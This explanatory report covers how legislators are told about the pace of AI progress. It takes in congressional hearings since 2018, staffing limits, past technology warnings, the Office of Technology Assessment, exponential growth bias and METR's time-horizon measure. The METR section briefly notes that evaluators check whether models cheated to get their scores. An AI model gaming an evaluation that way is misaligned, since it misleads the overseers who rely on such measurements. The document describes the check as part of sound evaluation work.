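# Telling legislators that AI could change society quickly

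## What legislators are told about the speed of AI, and where

Since at least 2018, researchers, company leaders and campaigners have told legislators that the effects of artificial intelligence could grow sharply within a few years. Many do so by testifying. In the US Congress, an expert who testifies gives a committee a written statement, has about five minutes to explain aloud why next year may be different from last year, and then answers questions.

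On 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come sooner than most people expected. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Barbara Comstock, who was chairing, had said in her opening remarks that AGI was decades away. Much of Brockman's argument, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), relied on the growth in computing power. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and he expected the trend to continue for another five years. He told the members that if a phone battery that lasts a day improved at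 the same rate, it would eventually last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years.

The arithmetic is correct. A span of 300,000 days is about 820 years, and five more years allow about 17 more doublings, which multiply the result by roughly 145,000. Growth by a constant factor in each equal period is exponential, and the absolute increases keep getting larger. A quantity that doubles every three and a half months grows about elevenfold in a year, so next year's increase is about eleven times last year's. As long as the trend lasts, someone who expects next year's increase to match last year's will greatly underestimate it.

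But computing power is an input, and Brockman acknowledged that it was an open question whether more of it, with better algorithms, would be enough for AGI. Even if he had been sure it would be, the subcommittees still would not have known what would happen to their constituents, or when.

### Three claims about speed

"AI is moving fast" can mean that AI systems are improving fast (capability), that they are being adopted fast (diffusion), or that society will change fast (effects). Speakers often switch between these meanings within a sentence. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the 2018 hearing contains some evidence for each.

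The evidence for capability is performance on the same task over time, preferably with a human score for comparison. Brockman's written statement gave a good example. On a difficult standard test of image recognition, accuracy rose from 75% in 2011 to around 98% in 2017, against about 95% for people. These scores measure improvement, but not whether any hospital or factory had started using such a system.

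Measuring diffusion requires figures on who uses AI, how often and for what. Brockman pointed to Google Translate, which switched to neural networks in 2016. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who testified alongside Brockman, cited a market forecast that spending on AI would reach $57.6 billion by 2021. She also cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could "theoretically" automate half of all current work activities. That estimate describes what technology could do, and employers had not automated half of all work.

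Effects are the hardest to show. Showing them requires data on jobs, wages, output or accidents, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates federal programmes for Congress, told the subcommittees that no comprehensive federal source of data on AI's employment effects existed. Asked about jobs, Persons said "nobody really knows". One of Persons's examples was the electronic toll tag, which can do almost nothing, but toll roads needed fewer collectors once drivers adopted it.

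Separating claims about capability from claims about jobs also shows that the witnesses disagreed mainly about capability. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, noticed that Brockman and the GAO differed on how soon AGI might come. Persons replied that many in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the rate of progress, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has defined it well. On jobs, the two witnesses nearly agreed, which a member who labeled one "fast" and the other "slow" would have missed. Both wanted better measurement, and Brockman added that people always overestimate how fast a new technology can change things in the short term.

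People who expect slow change can accept nearly all the evidence about AI's capabilities and still expect diffusion to be slow, since organisations have to buy, test and insure a new system and then rearrange their work around it. People who expect fast change can reply that some effects need very little diffusion. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that members at a House roundtable in April 2026 worried about Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had limited to selected customers because it could apparently get past conventional cybersecurity. They feared for banks and government agencies even though hardly anyone could use the model. The speed of an effect therefore depends largely on whether millions of users and workplaces must first adopt AI, as is mostly the case for employment, or whether a few capable users or attackers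 are enough, as may be the case for cyberattacks.

Two other terms, general-purpose technology and superintelligence, come up constantly in this material. A general-purpose technology is used across most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a claim about how broadly it applies and leaves open how fast change will come. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave senators much the same definition and added that such systems would also be faster and cheaper. The term describes a level of capability, so claims about when it would arrive and what would follow need separate arguments.

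### From 2018 to 2026

The House called its 2018 hearing to understand the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the question "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" Its chair, Nancy Mace, delivered opening remarks that ChatGPT had written, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*, and the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry told members that AI had reached "an inflection point". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that May and to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, at a hearing about winning the AI race. The House roundtable followed in April 2026, and Kokotajlo spoke at the Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September that year.

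### The settings and their limits

*Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, calls public hearings the "principal formal method" by which committees gather information early in policy making. Most of a hearing's content is written beforehand. The service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that witnesses usually file written testimony 24 to 72 hours ahead, that committees seldom limit its length, and that witnesses shorten it when they speak. Committee staff may summarise the statements, and they often draft the senators' questions. A witness who wants a senator to ask whether a trend in computing power implies anything about jobs therefore does well to raise the question in the written testimony, where the aide drafting the questions will find it.

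House rules also limit questioning, giving each committee member five minutes with a witness, including the answers. In 2018 Lipinski interrupted Persons's reply about AGI, apologised for being short of time, and moved on to jobs, so the most important disagreement of the morning got one answer from each side.

Everything witnesses say in public goes on the record, so careful claims serve them better than loose ones. Comstock's "decades away" and Brockman's battery can still be read there. The record also includes some information about a witness's interests, but less than readers might assume. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes a rule that required witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts, but not shares in an AI company.

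Written evidence can reach legislators even when its author does not appear in person. A medical emergency kept a fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, away from the 2018 hearing, but the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology still printed Carbonell's statement. Committees may also print letters from people who never testified. Written evidence has room for definitions, error margins and the difference between an input and an effect, but it may go unread. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, it received more than 10,000, according to *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026). That was an executive-branch exercise, but an aide with a full inbox faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

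Roundtables are less formal than hearings, and legislators talk more freely in them. At the one in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", which would be hard to ask in a televised hearing. But the discussion is also less focused. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min, the same session covered federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic fakes, military targeting, energy use and how a district might attract AI firms. The speed of change was one worry among many, and nobody was assigned to distinguish how fast the models were improving from how soon constituents would notice the effects.

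Closed briefings have no public audience, so a senator can admit to not following an argument and an expert can offer a guess without it making headlines. However, no opposing expert can check the claims afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a private session for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. When a committee formally closes a meeting, the Senate still requires a transcript unless the members vote otherwise, but the committee need not post it.

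Meetings in a legislator's office allow the most explanation per listener. The campaign group ControlAI offered British parliamentarians 45-minute meetings, while a typical opening statement in Congress lasts five minutes. Usually only one side presents at a meeting, so the legislator hears the case for fast change or the case against it, but rarely both in the same week.

State, regional and city legislatures also use these formats, sometimes on a larger scale. The New York City Council scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers for its hearing on 5 October 2026, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The council was considering bills that included whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch".

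### Who reads the material

Staff do most of the work on AI in a House member's office, and there are few of them. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, found an average of 15 people in a member's office in 2023, about eight in Washington and seven in the district. The law caps the office at 18 permanent employees and four others. District staff mainly deal with constituents, and the Committee on House Administration (2021) lists caseworkers and field representatives among the common posts there. The Washington staff have to cover management, scheduling and the press as well as legislation. That leaves only a handful of aides to divide all the policy work, so an aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too.

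Staffing has not grown with the workload. The average House office already had 15 people in 1977. Committee staff, who summarise testimony and draft questions, fell by 38% over the same period, from 1,891 to 1,170. Petersen counted entries in telephone directories, so the figures are approximate, but the drop is too large to be an artefact of that method. Senate offices are larger and vary more, from fewer than 20 staff to more than 60, according to *The Role of Congressional Staff* (2024), a guide from SGIM, a doctors' association.

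British legislators have even less help. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members of Parliament have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and that members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. García Martínez did the briefings for ControlAI, so the account comes from a campaigner, though the campaign's argument depends little on the staff numbers.

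Evidence on time points the same way but is weaker. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 81% of senior congressional staff surveyed in late 2023 felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. Only 138 of more than 2,700 people replied, and it is unclear whether the most overloaded were more or less likely to do so. In the survey's 2016 round, 6% were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, and 62% were dissatisfied, according to Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*. But the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

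Some of the expertise comes from fellowships that temporarily place scientists in government. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Mars rovers, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI through one of these fellowships in 2023 and 2024. Besides providing technical analysis of AI bills, Wagstaff worked on NASA, commercial space and aviation legislation, met with companies and constituents, and trained colleagues to use AI. Wagstaff counts 36 such fellows in Congress for about 90 openings, so most offices that wanted a scientist did not get one.

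Overloaded readers easily distort claims about speed when they shorten them. One hurried summary can turn "the computing power behind the largest training runs doubles every three and a half months" into "AI doubles every three and a half months", so that a measurement of one input becomes a claim about AI as a whole. Shortening also distorts sceptical testimony, as when "we lack data on job losses" becomes "there are no job losses". Wagstaff advises experts to write a single page and, if possible, bring it in person.

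## How earlier warnings of fast technological change turned out

Long before experts testified to Congress about AI, they warned it that technology was about to speed up. They testified about automation in 1955, the Year 2000 computer bug in the late 1990s, and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) in 2003. The committees published the testimony, so readers can compare the warnings with what happened.

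### Automation, 1955 to 1966

In October 1955, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report held nine days of hearings on automation. The witnesses included executives from General Electric and Ford, the union leader Walter Reuther, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War.

The subcommittee's findings in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) gave no figure for the pace of change. The members advised policymakers to look three to five years ahead or longer, when the results of wartime and postwar research would begin to "accumulate and compound". They thought it might be wrong to expect "more of the same", because electronics, atomic energy and computers were arriving together. They found comparisons with older kinds of mechanisation too reassuring, although witnesses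 had offered various candidates for the earliest example of automation.

They were calmer about jobs, expecting automation to affect only a small share of workers directly, though they worried about particular places, such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' switch to diesel engines had contributed to lasting unemployment. Among the witnesses, union representatives tended to expect the working week, then about 40 hours in manufacturing, to become much shorter, while most of the industrialists expected little change soon. The subcommittee recommended no broad economic legislation. It asked for more education, help for distressed areas and better statistics, and promised to review the subject regularly.

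Unemployment then rose from its level at the end of the Korean War and stayed higher after each recession. The historian Andrew Meade McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that there was an "automation panic" by the mid-1960s. Between July 1963 and March 1964, senators introduced four proposals for a commission. One of them, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), called for findings on the "recent and prospective pace" of technological change and on the changes likely within ten years. Congress created the commission in August 1964. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

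*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, reported that output per hour worked in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. That increase shortens the time output per hour takes to double from about 35 years to about 22. One study for the commission, by Frank Lynn, found that the average time from discovery to commercial product for 20 major innovations had fallen from 37 years around the start of the century to 14 years after 1945. Another, by Edwin Mansfield, found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster once a first firm had adopted them. The commission concluded that change had sped up and might speed up further, but that there had been no "sharp break" and probably would be none within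 ten years. It also reasoned that, with lags this long, most discoveries that would matter economically by 1976 must already be in commercial development.

The commission's argument about unemployment was partly arithmetic. If output per worker and the number of workers both grow, total output has to grow by roughly the sum of the two growth rates to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew only 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have been enough. After 1960 growth averaged slightly over 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965 while productivity kept rising. This is good evidence that weak demand, more than automation, had caused the high national unemployment rate.

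The members had read the same figures but still disagreed about the report's tone. Reuther and four others signed it but complained that it lacked urgency, given that the trend in productivity growth had risen by more than half. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty wrote that it understated technology's benefits, and described automation as a logical extension of 200 years of progress.

Unemployment fell from 5.0% when Congress set up the commission to 3.8% when the report came out in February 1966, according to the Conversable Economist (2014). The feared mass unemployment did not arrive, and productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. The industrialists had been closer than the unions about the working week. Average yearly hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year, which would shorten a 40-hour week by only about 1.2 to 1.6 hours in a decade. The 1955 worry about particular places was better founded.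 The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the report's introduction that plant closures had thrown whole one-industry communities into distress, and he called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. People therefore knew when the programs might fail, but disagreed about how much would fail. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee on the problem, did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By early 1999 his committee had concluded that talk of the death of civilisation was exaggerated but the problem was "very real", according to Baptist Press's *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

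The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, partly to get senior managers to take over a job they had left to technicians. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds and passed two laws, one that limited the liability of companies sharing information about the problem in good faith and another meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits. The committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives a Commerce Department estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion, and an estimate of $150 billion to $225 billion from the consultancy Gartner.

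Hundreds of faults followed, but none caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked poorly for a time. The committee judged the spending necessary, but it had helped lead the campaign it was assessing, and its own report contains evidence that some of the alarm was excessive. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. Analysis of tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

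Countries that had started late also came through with few problems, which the committee found "somewhat surprising". It suggested this was because late starters could use tools and experience from those that had started earlier, some organisations turned their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation. Under-reporting also hid some failures. Official reports from 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

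These explanations are plausible, but they do not show that the full $100 billion was needed. Repairs to billing and payment software probably prevented real failures, but people worried far too much about chips. Working out how much of the spending was needed would require comparing similar organisations that had prepared to different degrees, but the committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it published its report.

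### Ray Kurzweil on nanotechnology, 2003

Of these warnings, Ray Kurzweil's was the most like today's testimony about AI. Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, appeared before the House Committee on Science on 9 April 2003 with three other witnesses. He said that the capability of information technologies for a given price generally doubled every year, and that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. He concluded that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

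Over two decades, that rate would shrink a component's width by a factor of about 31. A component 3 micrometres wide in 2003 would be just under 100 nanometres in 2023, which meets one definition of nanotechnology that Kurzweil mentioned. A part one centimetre wide would still be about a third of a millimetre. The forecast was reasonable for things that were already tiny, and chips already had components smaller than 100 nanometres when he spoke.

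In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that people who assume the present rate of change will continue overestimate the short term and underestimate the long term. (Brockman told the House in 2018 that people overestimate the short term.) His examples included the human genome and the early internet. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the genome, and they doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. The internet had only tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s, but the number was doubling every year. He accepted that any single method eventually levels off, but expected a new one to take over each time. For computing, he thought the next would be three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably built from carbon nanotubes, which would dominate in the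 2010s.

Computing did keep improving quickly, but commercial processors are still made of silicon. His boldest forecasts for the 2020s were that people would be able to keep their bodies and brains healthy more or less indefinitely, and that almost any product could be made for pennies a pound. With three years of the decade left, neither is close. He also reassured the committee by pointing to computer viruses, which he said defenders had kept at "a nuisance level". In 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

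The forecast had little visible effect on what Congress did. The nanotechnology bill before the committee already provided for research on social and ethical effects. Kurzweil suggested giving such research a share of funding similar to the 3 to 5% in the Human Genome Project, and two members, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, later asked for 5%, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified at the same hearing, made a smaller proposal: panels of ordinary citizens to help assess the technology. Technopolis' *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), a post on Winner's blog, reports that the House included a version of this in the bill it passed that May.

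| Warning | Pace or date | Comparison | What Congress did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation hearings, 1955 | Effects building up over 3 to 5 years or longer | Earlier mechanisation | Passed no broad law, promised reviews | No mass unemployment, but lasting local losses |
| Automation debate, 1963–66 | Faster change, but no "sharp break" within ten years | Productivity growth before 1945 | Created a commission | Unemployment fell before the commission reported |
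| Year 2000 problem, 1998–99 | 1 January 2000 | A "bump in the road" or a world recession | Held 35 hearings, passed two laws, provided $3.35 billion | Hundreds of faults, no serious disruption |
| Kurzweil on nanotechnology, 2003 | Most technology nanoscale by the 2020s | The genome, the internet, computer viruses | House passed a research bill that covered social effects | Fast progress in computing, little sign of the rest |

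### Why the verdicts are hard to read

A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. The year 2000 problem is the usual example, but the automation debate has one too. Someone who predicted mass unemployment in 1963 could say that the tax cuts of 1964 prevented it. The commission would answer that if a tax cut could solve the problem, automation had never been its main cause. Forecasters can also use preparation to excuse a bad forecast, so it helps to look at what happened in places that did not prepare, and at predictions that could be tested before the predicted date, such as the estimate for embedded chips, which failed.

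A forecast can also be right about the direction of change and wrong about the date. The 1955 subcommittee expected computers to improve weather forecasts and handle airline reservations, and they did. Kurzweil may yet turn out to be right about nanotechnology in medicine. But a legislature has to decide in which year to spend money or pass a law, and a forecast that is 30 years early may be of little use for that. How much the error matters depends on the action. The better statistics that the 1955 subcommittee wanted would have been worth having at any speed of change, while a retraining programme for millions of displaced workers would have had few people to retrain. (Forecasts about AI since 2023 raise the same problem, and a later section covers them.)

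People tend to remember dramatic warnings that came to nothing and sceptics who were badly wrong, like the biochemists in Kurzweil's statement, because they make good stories. Kurzweil left out technologies whose exponential growth stopped early, which would not have helped his argument. Warnings that never got a hearing are harder to find, as are changes that nobody warned about. Michael Honda, who sponsored the nanotechnology bill with the committee's chairman, said in 2003 that Congress had missed its chance to consider the social effects of the internet and molecular genetics before they arrived. Neither would appear on a list of failed warnings. The four cases here come from the same skewed record and are far too few to estimate how often such warnings come true.

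The choice of witnesses also shapes the record, so agreement among them may reflect who was invited more than the technology itself. No witness in 1955 opposed automation. Winner (2003) recalls that no other witness in 2003 questioned the basic case for funding nanotechnology ahead of other national needs.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett said that congressional committees too often got their advice on a scientific programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. Other members of Congress objected that the executive branch had far more experts than they did. In 1972 Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies.

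Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. It could begin an assessment only if a committee chair or its board requested one, or if its director had consulted the board. Its reports set out options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over more than two decades. The budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, the year Congress voted to stop funding the office.

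Critics of the office probably complained most often that it was slow. Reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that they often came well after Congress had decided. Delay matters more when the subject is changing fast. At the rate Brockman described in 2018, the computing power in the largest AI training runs would grow about 35-fold in 18 months. Defenders replied that the office also gave briefings and testimony while its long studies were under way, and that many of the reports stayed useful for decades.

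Critics also accused the office of bias, most fiercely over its work on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged in a paper that some staff had set out to discredit the plan, though it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. A neutral adviser will struggle to avoid such disputes, because judging whether or how soon a technology will work also means judging somebody's policy.

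In 1995, when Congress was cutting the size of government, the argument that prevailed against the Office of Technology Assessment was that other agencies could do the same work. Ron Packard, who managed the funding bill in the House, made this argument while praising the office's staff. It has turned out to be partly true. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then created a dedicated science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 to 140 analysts. Thomas (2019) reports in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study Congress requested, recommended a new adviser and stronger existing bodies instead of a revival. But the academy had not evaluated a revival, because Congress was already building up the GAO, so the study is weak evidence against one.

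Supporters of a revival argue that Congress still depends too much on interested parties. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators who lack technical knowledge get it from briefings sponsored by AI companies, and that many of the people who understand AI best work for those companies. An office with its own experts could check claims from both companies and sceptics about the speed of progress before members had to vote.

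On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican introduced a House bill to revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes provisions that answer the old complaints fairly directly. The office would have to answer members' requests for technical help within 14 days, coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and publish how many assessments each party had asked for and received. Two weeks is enough to explain a graph or find the weak point in a forecast, but not to do research like Lynn and Mansfield's for the 1966 commission. The bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

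## Stating the pace of change in numbers

A legislator who hears that something in AI doubles every few months has to work out, usually in their head, what that means for next year. Most people guess far too low, often because they treat exponential growth as linear. Psychologists have documented this exponential growth bias since the 1970s, and a witness's choice of words can reduce it or make it worse.

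### An experiment on exponential growth

Some of the most useful evidence on wording comes from a study of how to describe an epidemic. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested four ways of describing the same outbreak on 25 and 26 March 2020, during Switzerland's first Covid-19 shutdown. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They answered online, with instructions to use their intuition instead of a calculator.

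The imaginary country had 974 cases. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every three days. Measures such as social distancing would slow this to 9% a day, doubling every eight days. Each student saw one of four versions, or frames. Two gave the daily growth rate and two gave the doubling time. Within each pair, students who saw one version had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days and how many the measures would prevent. Students who saw the other had to say how long the country would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain.

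At one doubling every three days, 974 cases become about a million in thirty days (974 × 2¹⁰ = 997,376). The measures would prevent about 985,000 of those cases, or delay the millionth case by about 50 days.

| Students saw | Students estimated | Median without measures | Share underestimating growth | Median benefit of measures | Share underestimating benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases | 15,000 | 90% | 8,600 cases | 94% |
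| Doubling time | Cases | 256,000 | 67% | 82,000 cases | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Time | 30 days (correct) | 42% | 60 days | 44% |
| Doubling time | Time | 30 days (correct) | 21% | 50 days (correct) | 36% |

People given the growth rate made a median guess of 15,000, about what four doublings would produce. That is much closer to linear growth than to the right answer. 26% of 974 is 253, and starting from 974 and adding 253 cases a day for 30 days gives roughly 8,600. People given the doubling time made a median guess of 256,000, or about eight doublings. That is still only a quarter of the right answer, but it is 17 times as large as the other guess. Few people can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their heads, but doubling is easy.

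The bias was weaker when growth was slow. At 9% a day, the correct answer was about 13,000 cases. The median guess was 5,000 among people given the growth rate and 15,000 among people given the doubling time.

Asking about time helped even more, though partly because that question is easier to get nearly right. Someone who miscounts by one doubling is wrong by half a million cases but by only three days. If students had guessed at random around the right answer, about half would have underestimated the benefit. The actual shares were 44% and 36%, so the systematic error had mostly gone, though individual guesses could still be poor. This may be good enough for a legislature, because laws and budgets have dates.

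Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Schonger and Sele report that, among those who estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group expected other people to guess too low, and most of them then guessed too low themselves. So a witness with five minutes before a committee would probably waste one by explaining exponential growth bias. Doing the multiplication aloud would be a better use of the time.

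The subjects were students, not legislators, who have staff to do calculations for them, so applying the results to a hearing on AI is an extrapolation. The students were also told how fast the disease would spread, so the experiment tested their arithmetic and not their judgment about whether growth would last. Most of the dispute about AI is over whether growth will last. A senator who hears "doubling every four months" and doubts that it will continue may be right or wrong, but that doubt is not exponential growth bias.

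### METR's time horizon

The measure that people now use most to express the pace of AI is the length of software task that the best systems can complete half the time. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The measure also reaches policymakers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which introduced an update to an international safety report backed by 30 countries, states that this length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

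That length is the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean to limit the effect of one very slow attempt. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and checks whether the model cheated to get its score.

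Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

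METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months. The update also reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

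Within days, press coverage was reporting these figures imprecisely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time in the original chart as four months, which makes the pace look barely changed since. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omitted both the 50% success rate and the restriction to software from the headline. Twenty-seven hours is also closer to three and a half eight-hour days than to a week. An aide summarising the number for a member should get it from METR.

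### Linear and logarithmic charts

Witnesses often show the time horizon on a chart, and its shape depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Each centimetre up a linear axis adds the same number of hours, while each centimetre up a logarithmic axis multiplies the hours by the same factor. Growth with a constant doubling time therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of older models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 5 hours 20 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). On a linear chart 20 centimetres high, with Opus 4.5 at the top, GPT-4 is 2 millimetres above the bottom and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than 4 centimetres. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, with GPT-4 at the bottom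 and Opus 4.5 at the top, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more than 12 centimetres up.

The linear chart shows how much larger the recent steps are in hours, but it also suggests that almost nothing happened until 2025 and then progress took off. That bend is misleading, because if a quantity doubles at a steady rate, a chart redrawn a year later will show the bend a year further to the right. The logarithmic chart shows whether the rate has changed, because a faster rate makes the line steeper. But a reader who misses the axis labels may take the straight line to mean steady, modest progress, which is the mistake the Swiss students made.

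There is some evidence that logarithmic charts help. In *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers* (2025), Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka found that their version of such a chart made forecasts more accurate, though people still had some difficulty. A witness with room for two charts could show a linear one and a logarithmic one. If there is no room for charts, the witness can state the doubling time and calculate the growth over a year.

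The logarithmic chart can mislead even a careful reader, because an equal multiple of hours may not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth as models passed through that range may be due more to the way progress was measured than to improvement in the models. Above half an hour, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to regular, so the problem matters less for today's models.

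### What the doubling time implies for next year

If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would double 3.33 times in a year. Two to the power of 3.33 is about 10, so the horizon would reach about 270 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it would double 1.71 times in a year, growing by a factor of about 3.3 to about 90 hours.

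METR has published other doubling times, and they give other answers:

| METR's estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | About 90 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About 190 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 460 hours |
| November 2026 | Latest update | About 3.6 months | 10 times | About 270 hours |

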